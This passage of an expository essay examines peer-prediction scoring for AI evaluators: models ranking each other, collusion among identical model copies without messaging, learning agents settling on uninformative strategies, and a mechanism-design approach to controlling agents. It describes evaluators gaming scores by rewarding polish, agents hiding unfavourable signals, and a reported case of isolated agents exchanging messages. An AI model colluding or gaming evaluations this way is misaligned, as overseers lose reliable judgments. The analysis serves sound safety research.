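Some researchers use agreement among models to produce a ranking, without rewarding honesty. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same questions and then rank all the answers, including their own, without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers combined the rankings with several voting rules. The Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest of the evaluators' pairwise preferences, did best on most measures.

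They compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. On a set of general questions, the combined ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, while single judges ranged from 0.02 to 0.31. Its agreement with people was highest on subjects such as mathematics and lower on creative writing. The comparison is rough because the human ranking covers the models' overall performance, not their answers to these questions.

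A voting rule can reduce the effect of a judge that favours its own answers, as this one did, but it doesn't give the judge an incentive to stop. A model could improve its chances of winning by ranking its own answer first and its strongest rival's last. The evaluators in this experiment weren't trained on the outcome, so the results don't show how they would vote if they were. Three of the six were versions of GPT-4o, and if those three shared a preference, they needed only one more vote for a majority in any comparison.

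For the school reform, such a ranking would show which evaluators the others find convincing. Nobody could compare it with a human ranking of the right answers, and people's preferences would be a doubtful substitute.

### Collusion without messages

Separating evaluators is a defence against deliberate coordination, but separation is hard to guarantee. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. Evaluators may also be able to coordinate without messages.

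The equilibrium argument assumes that one evaluator changes its strategy while the others keep theirs. But if one copy of a model reasons its way to a new strategy, identical copies with the same instructions will probably reach it too. The copies then in effect choose together, without having to communicate or trust each other. Each could work out that they would all score 0.50 by basing their answers on how polished a town's final report is, but only 0.18 by judging the reform.

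This requires evaluators that know the scoring rule and reason about it. Training could also make evaluators drift towards the same behaviour without either, as the players did in the 2014 candy experiment.

Shared errors make an honest panel more resistant to this drift. With independent signals, reporting polish scores higher than honesty once about 26% of the panel does it. If honest evaluators share half their signals, they score 0.34 with each other, and the threshold rises to 0.34/(0.34 + 0.50), or about 40%. However, the panel's honest reports still include the shared errors.

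Training can also favour a common method over a more accurate one. Suppose an evaluator has found an independent method that is right about 90% of towns. Using it, the evaluator agrees with an ordinary peer 74% of the time and scores 0.24. If it reads archives as its peers do, it is right about only 80% of towns but scores 0.34. Training it on the score would eliminate the better method, even though nobody had coordinated or reported dishonestly.

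### Evaluators that learn as they go

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) is a theoretical study of evaluators that adjust their strategies from one question to the next. In its model, two evaluators answer a long series of similar yes-or-no questions. On each question, an evaluator can report its signal, report the opposite, or say "yes" or "no" regardless of its signal.

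Economists often assume that learners have "no regret", meaning that in the long run they do essentially no worse than if they had used any single strategy throughout. Feng and colleagues proved that for any mechanism that bases each payment on a fixed number of recent questions, some of these learners never settle on honest reporting.

Their proof lets the two evaluators agree on a sequence of answers before they start. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two evaluators that follow the same patternless list of "yes" and "no" earn 0.50 each, the same as evaluators that report polish. If one reported its signal honestly while the other kept to the list, the honest one would earn nothing on average. Following the list leaves neither evaluator with any regret, even though neither has read a question.

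The same paper has a more encouraging result for pairs of evaluators that choose among strategies according to how much each strategy has earned them so far. If both evaluators favor the most successful strategy strongly enough, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule leads them either to both report honestly or to both report the opposite. Once honesty has earned more than the alternatives, each evaluator uses it more often, which increases what the other earns from honesty. This result supports the earlier simulations with replicator dynamics. With more than one pair, however, some pairs could end up reporting honestly while others report the opposite.

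The proof requires evaluators' signals to be positively correlated, but it doesn't require their errors to be independent. Evaluators with shared errors would therefore learn to report their signals honestly, including those errors.

The result doesn't carry over easily to language models, because the evaluators in it have only four strategies, none of which uses polish, the town's name or any other feature both evaluators can see. If they could report polish, the process that reinforces honesty could instead reinforce reporting polish, which scores higher. A language model has countless such strategies available, and similar models are likely to start with similar ones.

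### Rewards large enough for any outcome

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper from September 2026, Bergemann, Koh and Morris use peer scoring to control what AI agents do as well as what they report. They assume the designer doesn't know the agents' preferences or abilities, and show that peer scores can in principle induce any behaviour the agents are capable of.

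Their example has two agents and a state of the world that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the state is 1, both agents privately see H. If it is 0, one agent, chosen at random, sees L and the other sees H. The human wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0. Each agent always prefers action 1, so an agent that sees L has a reason to hide it.

An agent that sees H should think the other has also seen H with probability 2/3. One that sees L can be certain that the other has seen H. The designer treats each report as the corresponding forecast and applies a quadratic scoring rule, which gives these scores:

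| Report | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees H expects a score of 5/9 for reporting H and 1/3 for reporting L. An agent that sees L expects 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H. In both cases, honesty raises the expected score by 2/9.

The designer then tells both agents to take action 1 if both reported H, and action 0 otherwise. A second part of the reward cancels the agents' preference for action 1, and an agent that disobeys gets a reward of minus infinity. Agents that are honest and obedient do exactly what the human wants.

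The general result works because the designer can multiply the scores by any number. If an agent can gain at most *M* for its own purposes by lying, and lying lowers its expected score by at least *δ*, a multiplier of *M*/*δ* is enough to make honesty worthwhile. On the school panel, the two signals imply forecasts of 68% and 32% that a peer will say "better", and under this rule a lie lowers the expected score by about 0.26. An evaluator with up to 10 points to gain from lying would need a multiplier of about 39. If the forecasts were 51% and 50%, a lie would lower the expected score by only 0.0002, and the multiplier would have to be 50,000. If the forecasts were identical, no multiplier would work, for the reason Zhang and Chen gave.

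Such multipliers would be expensive if rewards were paid in money, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for an AI agent can be free and unlimited. In practice, a very large reward magnifies any error in the score, and training can't apply a reward of minus infinity. The theory also assumes that agents respond to rewards as intended, and developers can't take that for granted.

The designer also has to know what each type of agent believes about the others to give each the right forecast, though the agents don't need a common prior. In the example, suppose an agent that sees L is only 60% sure that the other has seen H. It expects 0.20 from honesty and 0.51 from lying, so it lies. Qiu and colleagues avoid this requirement by using a language model to supply the forecasts, but the score then depends on that model.

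The general formula is also harder to apply when the outcome is never measured, because the part of the reward that cancels an agent's preferences can depend on the true state. The example avoids this problem because the agents prefer action 1 in either state. But if an evaluator wanted to praise only the reforms that had failed, the designer could not cancel that preference without knowing which ones those were.

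### What the result leaves open

The theorem shows that the desired behaviour is an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria. In the example, suppose the first agent reports L and the second reports H, whatever they see. The first earns 1 and would get 7/9 by switching, while the second earns 1/9 and would get −1, so neither gains by switching alone. Both agents then always take action 0, which is right half the time, so the human's expected payoff falls from 1 to 1/2.

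There is also an equilibrium in which both agents ignore what they see and each reports H with probability 5/6. Each agent then scores 2/3 on average, the same as if both were honest. The human's payoff is again 1/2. A larger multiplier removes neither equilibrium because it scales all the scores equally.

Economists call a mechanism fully implementing if every equilibrium produces the intended outcome, and robust if this doesn't depend on precise knowledge of the agents' beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues call robust full implementation important and leave it to future work. Without it, an organiser who uses their scores needs another reason to expect the intended outcome, such as starting with honest evaluators. This need is greatest with copies of one model, which may be able to move together from one equilibrium to another.

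Another example in the paper does have only one equilibrium. Two agents observe the state and each chooses a number. The human wants both numbers to equal the state, but each agent prefers a number that is too high or too low by some private amount. The designer makes each agent's reward depend on the difference between the two numbers, which brings both close to the state. If one agent prefers to be 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low, the rewards can reduce both errors to 0.03 or less.

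Apart from their biases, the agents in this example already care about the state, which ties their answers to it in a way that training an evaluator only on peer scores would not. The designer also has to know how the two biases are related, and the biases must be in opposite directions. Two evaluators that learned the same mistakes would err in the same direction.
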